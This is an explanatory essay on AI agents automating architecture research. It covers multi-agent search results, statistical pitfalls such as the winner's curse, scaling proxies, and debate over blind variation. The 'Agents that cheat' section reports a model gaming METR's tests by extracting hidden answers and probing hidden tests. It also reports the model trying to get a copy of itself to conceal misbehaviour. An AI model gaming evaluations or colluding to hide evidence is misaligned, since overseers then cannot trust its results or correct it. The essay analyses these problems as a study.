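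In each of 80 rounds, one agent proposed a change to the memory of a linear-attention model. Two other agents reviewed the proposal, and if it passed, a fourth agent wrote the code. The program then trained a network with about 150 million parameters. At the end of the round, the proposing agent wrote down what it had learned. Some proposals failed, so the team tested only 63 designs.

The choice of agent for the next round balances past success against neglect. Each agent $i$ receives the score

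$$A_i = \bar{r}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_i}},$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is its average reward, $N_i$ the number of rounds it has had, and $N$ the total for all agents. Recent rounds count for more in all three. An agent earns a reward only if its design beats the team's best. Suppose that $N$ is 40 and $c$ is 0.2. An agent with an average reward of 0.10 from eight rounds scores 0.24, while one with 0.02 from two rounds scores 0.29. The less successful agent gets the next turn because the team still knows little about it.

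The best design was Context-First DeltaNet. It extends Gated DeltaNet-2, a human design with a memory matrix $S$ like DeltaNet's. The team added a vector $c$ that contributes equally to every lookup, so the memory's prediction for a key $k$ is $Sk + c$. For example, if the correct value is 10 and the matrix and vector give 4 and 2, the error is 4. The vector corrects part of the error first. If it corrects half, the matrix has to correct only the remaining 2.

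An agent specializing in linear attention added the vector, building on a published method, and other agents refined it. One revision updated the matrix first, which improved word prediction but made retrieval and common-sense reasoning worse. An agent with a background in predictive representations studied that result and reversed the order, which led to the best design. A strict keep-or-revert rule would have discarded the result that prompted this change.

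Liu and colleagues then trained the design at 1.3 billion parameters and compared it with three human designs. They gave each model the same amount of computation, which makes the comparison fairer than the ASI-Arch one, where each model received the same amount of text. Lower is better in the first two columns, and the other columns show accuracy in per cent.

| Model | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Common sense | Finding hidden facts | Realistic retrieval |
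|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.27 | 12.04 | 53.73 | 54.99 | 33.17 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 16.05 | 11.66 | 53.90 | 59.11 | 32.47 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 16.05 | 11.22 | 52.65 | 66.86 | 32.52 |
| Context-First DeltaNet | 15.74 | 11.04 | 54.53 | 67.29 | 33.41 |

The new design leads in every column, though often narrowly. On the 14 tests of finding a hidden fact, it beat Gated DeltaNet-2 on six, lost on six and tied on two. Each model was trained only once, so the smaller differences could be chance.

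The search also exploited a weakness in its own test. To save time, the retrieval test showed the model the first token of the answer and checked whether it predicted the rest. On this test, the new design scored 50.0% at the small size, against 28.9% for Gated DeltaNet-2. When the models had to produce the whole answer, the scores were 29.8% and 25.8%. On the easiest task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, the new design scored 98% on the quick test and 1% on the full one.

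Liu and colleagues removed parts of the organisation one at a time to see which ones helped. They measured success as the average improvement over Gated DeltaNet-2 in prediction, common sense and retrieval, each scaled by how much it usually varies. The full team's best score was 1.04. It fell to 0.76 when the agents took turns, to 0.56 when they lost their private notes between rounds, and to 0.54 when they didn't have different backgrounds.

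Each version ran only once, and if team organisation made no difference, the full team would still have had roughly a one-in-four chance of coming first. The team without backgrounds found its best design in round 22 and never improved on it, while the full team found its best in round 68. If all 80 rounds had been random draws, the best design would have come in the first 22 more than a quarter of the time, so the early peak is only weak evidence of saturation. The results are consistent with varied backgrounds and memory delaying saturation, but establishing this would take several runs of each version.

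The agents chose their own hypotheses, but people still decided how to judge the designs, and that choice affected what the team found. In a separate search that rewarded only word prediction, the best design had a lower LAMBADA perplexity than Context-First DeltaNet at the small size (46.4 versus 52.3) but did worse on the other measures.

### Questions without a score

In all three studies, the agents had a numerical score that showed whether a change had worked. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without such a score. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from a model's usual data. Neither was an architecture search.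 The agents had six days and $3,000 to spend on the language model, plus GPU time. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the data paper got a 1. The reviewers found the writing hard to follow and the experiments poorly chosen. In the data paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. The paper's reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

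The agents had started well. The reviewers liked the literature reviews and found that the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agent, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing.

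The agents' main weakness was judging their own progress. They rejected ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then settled for safer ones. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then tried no new ones, although it had 110 hours left. Both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

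Better feedback would probably not have been enough, because the agents already had plenty. Over 15 rounds, an AI reviewer never accepted a draft and pointed out many of the problems human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. The AI reviewer may also be unreliable, since it saw only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too.

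Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different workflow. This agent found a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial changes to the data. But its experiments were still too small, and it made no original contribution. It also spent the $3,000 in just over two days, before it had properly tested its best idea.

The evidence comes from only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Several of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the papers' faults were too plain for bias to explain the rejections. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, although the agents had explicit instructions about length.

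### Workflow or model

An experiment can separate the workflow's contribution from the model's by changing one and keeping the other the same. Few of these experiments did this cleanly, so most of the entries below are tentative.

| Failure | Probable source | Effect of newer or stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Building only on the current best design | Mostly the workflow, whose rule requires it (one run) | Not tested under the same rule |
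| Avoiding bold ideas after one fails | Probably the model, since the rules allowed another attempt (one run) | Not tested |
| Defective parts in a search space | The model, since other models succeeded in the same workflow | Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better than Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.6 |
| Getting stuck on technical errors | Both | Much reduced: Opus 4.8 needed help with one bug |
| Testing ideas on small or artificial data | Probably the model, since it happened in two workflows | Partly reduced: GPT-5.6 Sol used real data, but too little testing |
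| Misjudging time and money | Probably the model | Not solved: Opus 4.8 spent too little and GPT-5.6 Sol too much |
| Staying with a failing approach | Both: the agents could restart, but they had to hand in a paper | Unclear: the GPT-6 Astra team kept improving, but it had a score to follow |

More computation may reduce some failures. In trial runs with Opus 4.8's extended reasoning switched off, the literature reviews and the writing were much worse, though the main mistakes were the same. Having a model redesign the workflow helped less. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of those trial runs and asked it to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them solved the main problems.

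It is hard to tell what caused the GPT-6 Astra team's progress, because its members had a newer model, varied backgrounds, private notes and a numerical score all at once. The study's comparisons suggest that the way the team was organised helped, but they don't show how an older model would have done in the same team. None of the four studies gave GPT-6 Astra a question without a score, the kind of question on which the earlier models failed most clearly.

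## How can a real improvement be told from luck or a gamed test?

A score only estimates how good a design is. Training starts from random weights and a test has a limited number of questions, so the same design can score 95.0% in one run and 95.5% in the next. When this random variation is larger than the available improvements, a search can fail to make progress even if many of its proposals are good.

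Suppose that out of every 100 changes an agent proposes, 40 raise accuracy by 0.1 points and 60 lower it by 0.1. With a perfect test, the agent would keep only the helpful changes and gain 4 points. Suppose instead that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.4 points, and that the agent trains the old and new designs once each and keeps whichever scores higher. It keeps 57% of the helpful changes and 43% of the harmful ones, or about 23 helpful and 26 harmful changes. After 100 proposals, the network is on average 0.3 points worse than at the start, although the agent has recorded about 49 changes as improvements because they scored higher.

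Averaging 16 runs of each design would reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 points. The agent would then gain 1.6 points but need 16 times as much computation.

Searches that compare each new design with the stored score of the current best can stall when that score was lucky, and in the log this looks the same as saturation. If the current best once scored a full point above its true level, a rival that is really 0.1 points better has about a 1% chance of beating that score in one attempt.

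### The winner's curse

The best of many measured designs is usually not as good as its score, because lucky designs rise to the top of a ranking. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is easiest to see when all the designs are equally good and differ only by luck. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ designs will on average appear better than it is by

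$$\sigma\, m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Equally good designs | $m_n$ | Apparent gain of the best one if $\sigma$ is 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.465 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 |

A search through 100 equally good designs would therefore show a gain of about one point. Training and testing the winner again would, on average, erase that gain.

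In practice designs do differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation $\tau$, the expected real share of a design's lead over the average design is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\tau$ at 0.2 points and $\sigma$ at 0.4, this share is 20%, so a design that leads by one point is probably only about 0.2 points better. The share falls as the designs in a search space become more alike, so carefully built cell spaces are especially prone to false winners.

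### Gains of less than a point

Many published gains are small enough for luck to matter. On CIFAR-10, NASNet's lead over the best human design was 0.16 percentage points, or 16 of the 10,000 test pictures. For a network with an error of about 2.5%, the choice of test pictures alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.16 points in the measured error.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, measured how much scores vary between training runs for language models about the same size as ASI-Arch's finalists. They trained a standard transformer with 1.2 billion parameters three times. Its average accuracy over 12 benchmarks was 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, a standard deviation of 0.21 points. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 1.3 points. They also trained two modified models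 three times each. Pooling all nine runs narrows the range to about 0.11 to 0.36 points, if the three models are equally noisy.

The best of ASI-Arch's five finalists led the average of the five by 0.41 points. Luck alone would give the best of five equal designs a lead of 0.24 points if the noise is 0.21, and 0.465 points if it is 0.4. So there is little reason to think the winner is better than the other four.

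The five designs' average gain of 0.56 points over DeltaNet doesn't depend on selecting the best design, but it depends on a single run of DeltaNet. If that run scored low by chance, all five designs look better than they are. The standard error of the average gain is $\sigma\sqrt{1+1/5}$, which is 0.23 points at the lower noise level and 0.44 at the higher one. The gain is probably real if the noise is close to what Zhao and colleagues measured, and uncertain if it is twice that.

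More runs would settle this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, a study has to train each of the two designs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

times. With $\sigma$ at 0.4, a gain of one point takes three runs of each design, and a gain of 0.3 points takes 28. Each of Zhao and colleagues' runs at 1.2 billion parameters took eight chips about 16 hours. At that rate, the 56 runs would use about 7,200 chip-hours, over a third of what the whole ASI-Arch project used.

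Repeated training runs show whether a gain persists when the model is retrained, but every run may share the same advantage on the benchmarks that guided the search. Checking whether the gain extends to other questions requires new tests, and on such tests ASI-Arch's finalists kept less than half of their average gain. A convincing comparison would train the finalists and the baseline several times and score them all on questions the search had never used.

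### Nineteen changes to the transformer

Testing many ideas also produces false successes even when nobody picks a single winner. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 published changes to the transformer, training every model on the same text with the same settings. Six scored more than two standard deviations above the unmodified model, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. If none of the 19 changes had any effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1-0.95^{19}$, or 62%.

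A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Only two of the six improvements passed this stricter standard. One, Softpick, sets small attention weights to exactly zero and gained 0.93 points. Two more runs gave almost the same average, so the gain was not just a lucky first result. The other, HybridNorm, changes where the network rescales its internal values. Zhao and colleagues tried three times to train it at 3 billion parameters, and training broke down each time.

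The training settings weren't tuned for each change, so some of the changes that failed might work with different settings. HybridNorm's breakdown still shows that a change can pass a strict statistical test at one model size and be unusable at the next.

### From small models to large ones

Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer in a shared setup at around 223 million parameters. Most did not help. Those that did were usually minor changes, made the model larger or slower, or came from the same code base the team was using. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed they were correct. This suggests that many of the original gains depended on details of the original code.

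*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures at several sizes, including the Evolved Transformer, which an evolutionary architecture search had found. The table gives the loss on held-out text (lower is better).

| Size (parameters, standard / evolved) | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16 million / 19 million) | 2.47 | 2.45 |
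| Small (60 million / 79 million) | 2.02 | 2.04 |
| Base (223 million / 218 million) | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| Large (738 million / 1.0 billion) | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| XL (2.9 billion / 2.2 billion) | 1.49 | 1.55 |

A search that tested only tiny models would have selected the Evolved Transformer. Performer, an early form of linear attention, did worse than the standard transformer at every size and improved less with scale. From base to large, its loss fell from 2.23 to 2.16, while the standard transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61.

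Rankings can reverse because designs improve at different rates as they grow. A common formula for the loss of a model with $p$ parameters and $d$ tokens of training text is

$$\mathcal{L}(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data become, and the other Greek letters are constants fitted to experiments. A low $\zeta$ helps small models, while a high $\iota$ means the design gains more from extra parameters. Suppose that at 10 million parameters the middle term is 1.00 for design A and 1.10 for design B. If each tenfold increase in size multiplies A's term by 0.8 and B's by 0.7, the terms will be 0.80 and 0.77 at 100 million parameters, and B will have overtaken A.

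A proxy test can be judged by its "decision accuracy", the share of pairs that small and large models rank in the same order. Coin-flipping would score 50%. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) applies this measure to the choice of training text, but it also works for architectures. Zhao and colleagues successfully trained ten of their models at both 1.2 and 3 billion parameters, and the two sizes agree on 31 of the 45 pairs (69%). But the agreement comes from easy cases, such as two very poor designs. Among the seven models that beat the baseline at both sizes, only 7 of 21 pairs keep their order. The differences between those seven are small and most of the scores come from single runs, so luck could explain the changes in order as well as scale can.

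ASI-Arch's small test was no better at ranking good designs. Xu and colleagues list scores for their 105 selected designs. At 20 million parameters, the ten best designs averaged about 3.2 points more than the seven that scored below Gated DeltaNet, but at 340 million, the same ten led the same seven by only 0.15 points. The list leaves out designs that failed at 340 million parameters, so the small test may still have been useful for removing bad ones. The small test used only 500 questions per benchmark, which alone could shift a design's average by around 0.8 points.

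Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are more optimistic. They argue that small models give misleading results mainly because researchers don't tune them enough. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen training settings came close to the best achievable result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, a 95% chance of finding a good setting takes 37 random tries at the smaller size and ten at the larger one. When they tried four settings per model size, they found no regular relationship between size and loss. With 256 settings per size, they found an accurate relationship using models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and checked it on models of up to 268 million.

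An architecture search that trains every candidate once, with the same settings, may favor designs that happen to suit those settings. Tuning each candidate properly would make the proxy test take much more compute, though a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU. The settings may also need to change later, as happened when several of one agent's choices reversed on a larger network.

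Lourie and colleagues advise against relying on exact forecasts for much larger models, even with good tuning, because small errors compound. They trust broader patterns more. In their experiments, transformers that rescale values before each layer's computation increasingly outperformed those that rescale them afterwards as the models grew. This fits HybridNorm's failure, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to rescaling after the feedforward layers.

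Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if their loss is the same, but Zhao and colleagues found large exceptions among changes to attention. Sigmoid Attention had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline, but its benchmark accuracy was 16 points lower. Another design had a loss 13% above the baseline, but its accuracy was only 6 points lower. Loss alone therefore seems an unsafe measure for a search that changes attention.

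A single proxy may not suit all the candidates. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) tested four recommendation models with proxies that take less compute than full training, and the best proxy was different for each model. A search that uses one proxy for every candidate could favour the designs that proxy predicts well.

### Designs that see the answer

Some designs score well because they invalidate the test, for example by giving a language model access to the word it has to predict. This can happen because training processes a whole text at once to save time, so the code has to hide later tokens from earlier positions. Suppose a faulty new layer mixes each position's internal values with those of the next position. In "The cat sat", the values at "The" would then contain information about "cat", the word the model has to predict there.

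The loss also drops on new text, because the evaluation, like training, processes whole texts at once and so gives the model access to the next word. Repeated runs and fresh questions would show the same false gain. The fault appears only when the model generates text, because the next word does not exist yet.

ASI-Arch discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, a rule that catches severe leaks but not mild ones. An error that revealed the next token at one position in 20 would lower the loss by about 5%, from 4.57 to 4.35 at the small size. Several of the 105 selected designs had losses that low, so a loss of 4.35 alone wouldn't look suspicious.

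Xu and colleagues therefore added a causality check at 340 million parameters. It changes the tokens after position $t$ and tests whether the internal values $h_t$ stay the same:

$$h_t(x_1,\dots,x_t,\,x_{t+1},\dots,x_T) = h_t(x_1,\dots,x_t,\,x'_{t+1},\dots,x'_T).$$

In the faulty layer, replacing "cat" with "dog" changes the values at "The", which exposes the leak whatever the score. The check has to cover enough positions, because an error might occur only where the program divides a long text into chunks. At 20 million parameters, the system relied on code analysis and a language model's review instead. Some leaking designs may have passed these checks and been used as parents for later ones.

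### Agents that cheat

An agent that can write code may also find ways to exploit a test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

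METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup, though it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

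Suppose that a model solves three of ten long tasks properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators discard those four attempts. The time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, so this choice can move it a long way. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it did:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
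|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

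### Checks from inside and outside

An AI system can run many of these checks on its own work. It can repeat a training run, correct for the number of designs it has tried, compare how designs rank at two sizes, and change later tokens to look for leaks. These are fixed procedures whose results other people or programs can reproduce. The system needs enough computation and a workflow that requires the checks, because it may otherwise skip them.

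Fresh tests are harder to provide when a system has to supply its own. It can write new questions or set some aside, but they stop being fresh once the search can read them or use scores on them to adjust its designs. A separate AI could guard the questions if it didn't cooperate with the one being tested, but it might. According to METR, OpenAI reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

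The rules of the test also have to come from outside the search. If GPT-5.6 Sol could have decided which methods were allowed, it could have turned an 11-hour result into a 270-hour one without becoming more capable. The choice between loss and benchmark accuracy also has to be made outside the search, because it depends on what people want the model for.

Practical use provides another outside standard. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, argues that recursive self-improvement would require exhaustive testing in real-world settings. Such tests are harder to game than a benchmark, but they are slow and also measure only what someone has chosen to record.

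Outside evaluators also have limits. OpenAI had the legal right to block METR's conclusions where they relied on confidential information, and METR warns against treating its evaluation as robust formal oversight. If a later model appears to cheat less, it may have become more honest or better at avoiding detection. METR says telling these apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a normal pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

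## Would improvements become random without human guidance?

People can steer a search by working out why a model fails, as well as by testing it. Suppose a linear-attention model repeatedly loses names from the start of a long text. An engineer who knows that its memory has a fixed size can guess that new entries are overwriting old ones, and will try changing the memory before the activation function. Turing (1950) described this advantage when he compared building a learning machine with evolution. He wrote that the experimenter "is not restricted to random mutations", because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

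The claim that improvements would become random rests on the possibility that designs will become too complicated for people to understand. Nobody could then trace the causes of their weaknesses, and only trial and error would remain. If few of the countless possible changes help, trial and error might take so long that progress almost stops.

Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020) argues something close to this in response to AutoML-Zero, the search that built models from basic mathematical operations. It quotes Eric Holloway, who argues that random changes can tune a program's settings but can't find brand new solutions because the space of programs is too large. He adds that optimising for a fixed goal produces quick hacks, and that people have to stay in the loop because they are the only known source of fundamental insights. This conclusion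 fits the "human exceptionalism" that the site's publisher promotes.

In the same article, the programmer Jonathan Bartlett appeals to the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which show that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But the theorems give human engineers no advantage either. A method beats others only by using some regularity in the problem, and the mathematics is the same whether a person or a program knows about it.

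The essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* lists several advantages of intelligence over evolution, such as thinking ahead and copying other people's solutions, but argues that "both rely on dumb luck when it comes to genuine novelty". If so, human researchers rely on luck too, and removing them would not make discoveries more random. A commenter on an earlier version of the essay, *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, objected that much innovation is engineering based on known physical laws.

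"Random" can mean three different things in this debate:

- Proposals are blind if the system makes changes without regard to whether they are likely to help.
- Selection is unreliable if the test can't tell better designs from worse ones.
- Improvements are unexplained if they reliably help but nobody knows why.

A search can have any one of these problems without the others. For example, when a medicine cures people for unknown reasons, the improvement is unexplained but not random.

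### How often a blind change helps

In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher worked out how often a random change improves something that already works fairly well. His geometric model represents an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its $n$ features. The best possible combination of features is another point, at a distance $d$ from the organism. A mutation moves the organism a distance $r$ in a random direction, and helps if it brings the organism closer to the best point.

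Let $u$ be the cosine of the angle between the change and the direct route to the best point. It is 1 for a change straight towards that point, 0 for a sideways change and −1 for one straight away from it. The new distance $d'$ follows from

$$d'^2 = d^2 + r^2 - 2dr\,u,$$

so the change helps only if $u$ is greater than $r/2d$. In $n$ dimensions, the $u$ of a random direction has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and roughly follows a bell curve. The chance that a change helps is therefore about

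$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2d}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

| Features ($n$) | Chance that a change helps if $r$ is a fifth of $d$ | If $r$ is a fiftieth of $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 49% |
| 100 | 16% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 38% |

The chance that a random change helps falls as the number of features, $n$, grows, because almost every random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the best point, and a perpendicular step leads away from that point. Smaller steps are more likely to help but gain less. At the step size that best balances the two, about 27% of changes help, and each proposal closes on average about $0.2/n$ of the remaining distance, provided a perfect test discards the failures. Halving the distance then takes about $3.4n$ proposals, or 3,400 for a design with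 1,000 features. That would take 12 days with five-minute tests and almost a year with tests of two and a half hours. Random changes filtered by a reliable test therefore still make progress, but the number of proposals needed grows in proportion to the number of features.

Progress also slows as the design improves, unless the steps shrink. With 100 features and steps a fifth of the distance to the best design, 16% of changes help at first. Once that distance has halved, steps of the original size help only 2.3% of the time. The success rate can therefore fall, as it did in the agents' runs described earlier, even if the proposals are as well informed as before.

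A little knowledge greatly raises the chance of success. Suppose a proposer with 1,000 features to adjust has just enough knowledge to raise the average $u$ from 0 to 0.1, which turns its typical change from 90 degrees off the direct route to 84. If each step is a fifth as long as that route, the chance of success rises from 0.08% to 50%. Losing human understanding would greatly lower that chance if nothing replaced it, but even a crude replacement would recover most of the loss.

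All this depends on the test that decides which changes to keep. If the search accepted changes at random, the average $u$ would be 0, and each change would add $r^2$ to the squared distance on average. After 25 such changes, each a fifth as long as the original distance to the best point, the design would typically be about 41% further from that point than at the start. Unreliable selection is therefore worse than blind proposals, which only slow the search down.

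Fisher's simplified model has one peak, and every feature matters equally. In a network, usually only a few settings matter, which makes blind search easier than the model suggests. But replacing an attention layer is a large step, and the best designs may lie on a separate peak that hill-climbing can't reach.

### Whether AI proposals are blind

A proposer that could not tell good changes from bad would improve a program as often when trying to make it worse as when trying to make it better. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, ran almost exactly this test. They had three language models each propose 96 changes to working programs for eight small tasks from past machine-learning competitions, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. They asked for improvements half the time and for plausible changes that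 would lower the score the other half.

| Model | Score improved when asked to improve it | Score improved when asked to worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 27% |

Kimi K3, the weakest of the three models, did not propose changes at random. Its changes helped 52% of the time, which is close to even odds, but they helped only about half as often when it was asked to make harmful changes.

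The researchers also had five models predict the new score before each run. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49, so they accounted for about half of the variation in the results. If predictions and results follow bell curves, the idea a model ranks highest will beat a randomly chosen idea by, on average, $\sqrt{R^2}$ times as much as the best idea would. That is 70% as much for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. The models were worst at predicting large effects. Opus 5.5 predicted changes only about 60% as large as the real ones, so a search relying on its predictions could mistake a large gain for a minor one.

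These were small, familiar tasks, and the starting programs had mediocre scores, which left many well-known improvements to find. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, and four of the five researchers work at a start-up, Autolab AI. The results show that current models have useful intuition about familiar tasks, but can't show how far it extends beyond them.

Human intuition about which research ideas will work is less reliable than the claim implies. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave experts 45 pairs of ideas from published research on language and asked which idea had worked better. Five experts voted on each pair, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search for papers. It was right 64.4%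 of the time on the same pairs. The gap is seven pairs, so luck could explain it, but the trained model reached 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, later trained much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, to make the same kind of comparison.

The experts may be better than this at rejecting hopeless ideas, since the pairs came from published papers and most hopeless ideas are never published. They also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, while a researcher might think about an idea for weeks. Still, if experts can barely tell which of two serious ideas will work, they guide the search less precisely than Turing's experimenter, who can trace the cause of a weakness.

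A defender of the claim could reasonably reply that proposals could still become random later. The models learned from human papers which designs are promising, and what they learned might stop applying as soon as designs no longer resemble anything people have written about.

This depends on whether an AI can build up new knowledge from its own experiments. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, which follows the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that people's informed guesses also rest on what they remember of earlier trial and error. On that account, the one remembering need not be human. Some of the agents described earlier did better when they could learn from their own results, as in EvoTreeNAD's comparison of search strategies. But they all worked on designs close to published ones, so the defender's reply remains untested.

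### Evolution as a model for AI development

Evolution produced eyes, wings and brains from mutations that occurred regardless of whether they would help. This shows that blind variation can lead to complex structures, but the process took billions of years, and people disagree about what that implies for AI.

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky treats evolution and human intelligence as two processes that find rare good designs in a vast space of bad ones. Evolution takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. On this view, an AI that understood its own design could also change it deliberately, so its search wouldn't slow to evolution's pace without people. Yudkowsky calls this argument "mere analogic reasoning", and it assumes that the AI understands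 itself, which someone who expects random improvements would deny.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes doubts that an evolution-like search will produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the broad abilities of a person). He argues that people invented and understood every well-known learning algorithm, while architecture search only adjusts a few settings inside algorithms they wrote. He also thinks automated search suits programs that run quickly but are too complicated to write by hand, such as a trained network that labels pictures. He considers it less suited to learning algorithms, which can take weeks to run and rest on simple principles that people can work out.

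Byrnes wrote this when GPT-3 was a leading model, and agents have since gone beyond adjusting a few settings. The team of 16 agents described earlier wrote a new rule for updating a model's memory. The agents read about earlier work, formed hypotheses and tested them, which is closer to what Byrnes calls "the usual engineering approach" than to evolution. His argument against blind search may well be right, but it implies only that the designer has to understand something about the design, not that the designer has to be a person.

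Evolution is also a poor guide to how quickly agents could improve AI designs, because most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. An agent can leave its code, results and notes to the next one. If those notes are good, the next agent starts with better guesses, whereas new mutations are just as random as earlier ones.

### Steering without understanding

If AI proposals stayed well informed and the tests stayed sound, the improvements would be real even if people could no longer explain why the new designs worked. But people might then be unable to direct those improvements.

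AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* argues that developing AI without understanding it might be dangerous. It reasons that people have mostly developed technology by understanding how it works, that systems nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted effects, and that in a powerful system those effects could be catastrophic. It also gives the counterargument that developing technology without understanding it may not be so rare. Drug development, for example, seems to involve a lot of trial and error.

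The design of neural networks may be another example. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, found that several gated layers improved the model. He did not explain why they worked and jokingly credited divine benevolence, but many later language models use one of them. When Yang and colleagues filled cells with operations they expected to do worse, accuracy hardly changed. Designers understand some of their choices well, such as why a convolution suits pictures or why attention needs much more computation on long texts. But they have relied on results for many of the details, so losing the explanation would be a smaller change than it sounds.

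Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of its inner workings, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also noted that if the teacher can only reward and punish, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A verdict of "keep" or "discard" carries at most one bit, so a thousand verdicts carry at most 125 bytes, about two lines of text. An explanation such as "the memory overwrites names" can rule out thousands of useless changes at once. People who guide the search by results alone can make up some of the difference by reporting scores on many separate tests, but they will need more experiments to achieve the same effect.

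People can also check for particular faults without understanding the design. The check for leaks described earlier works the same way on a layer that nobody can explain, but somebody had to know that leaks were possible. Guiding the search by results protects people only from faults they have thought of, so understanding the design is most valuable for catching the others.

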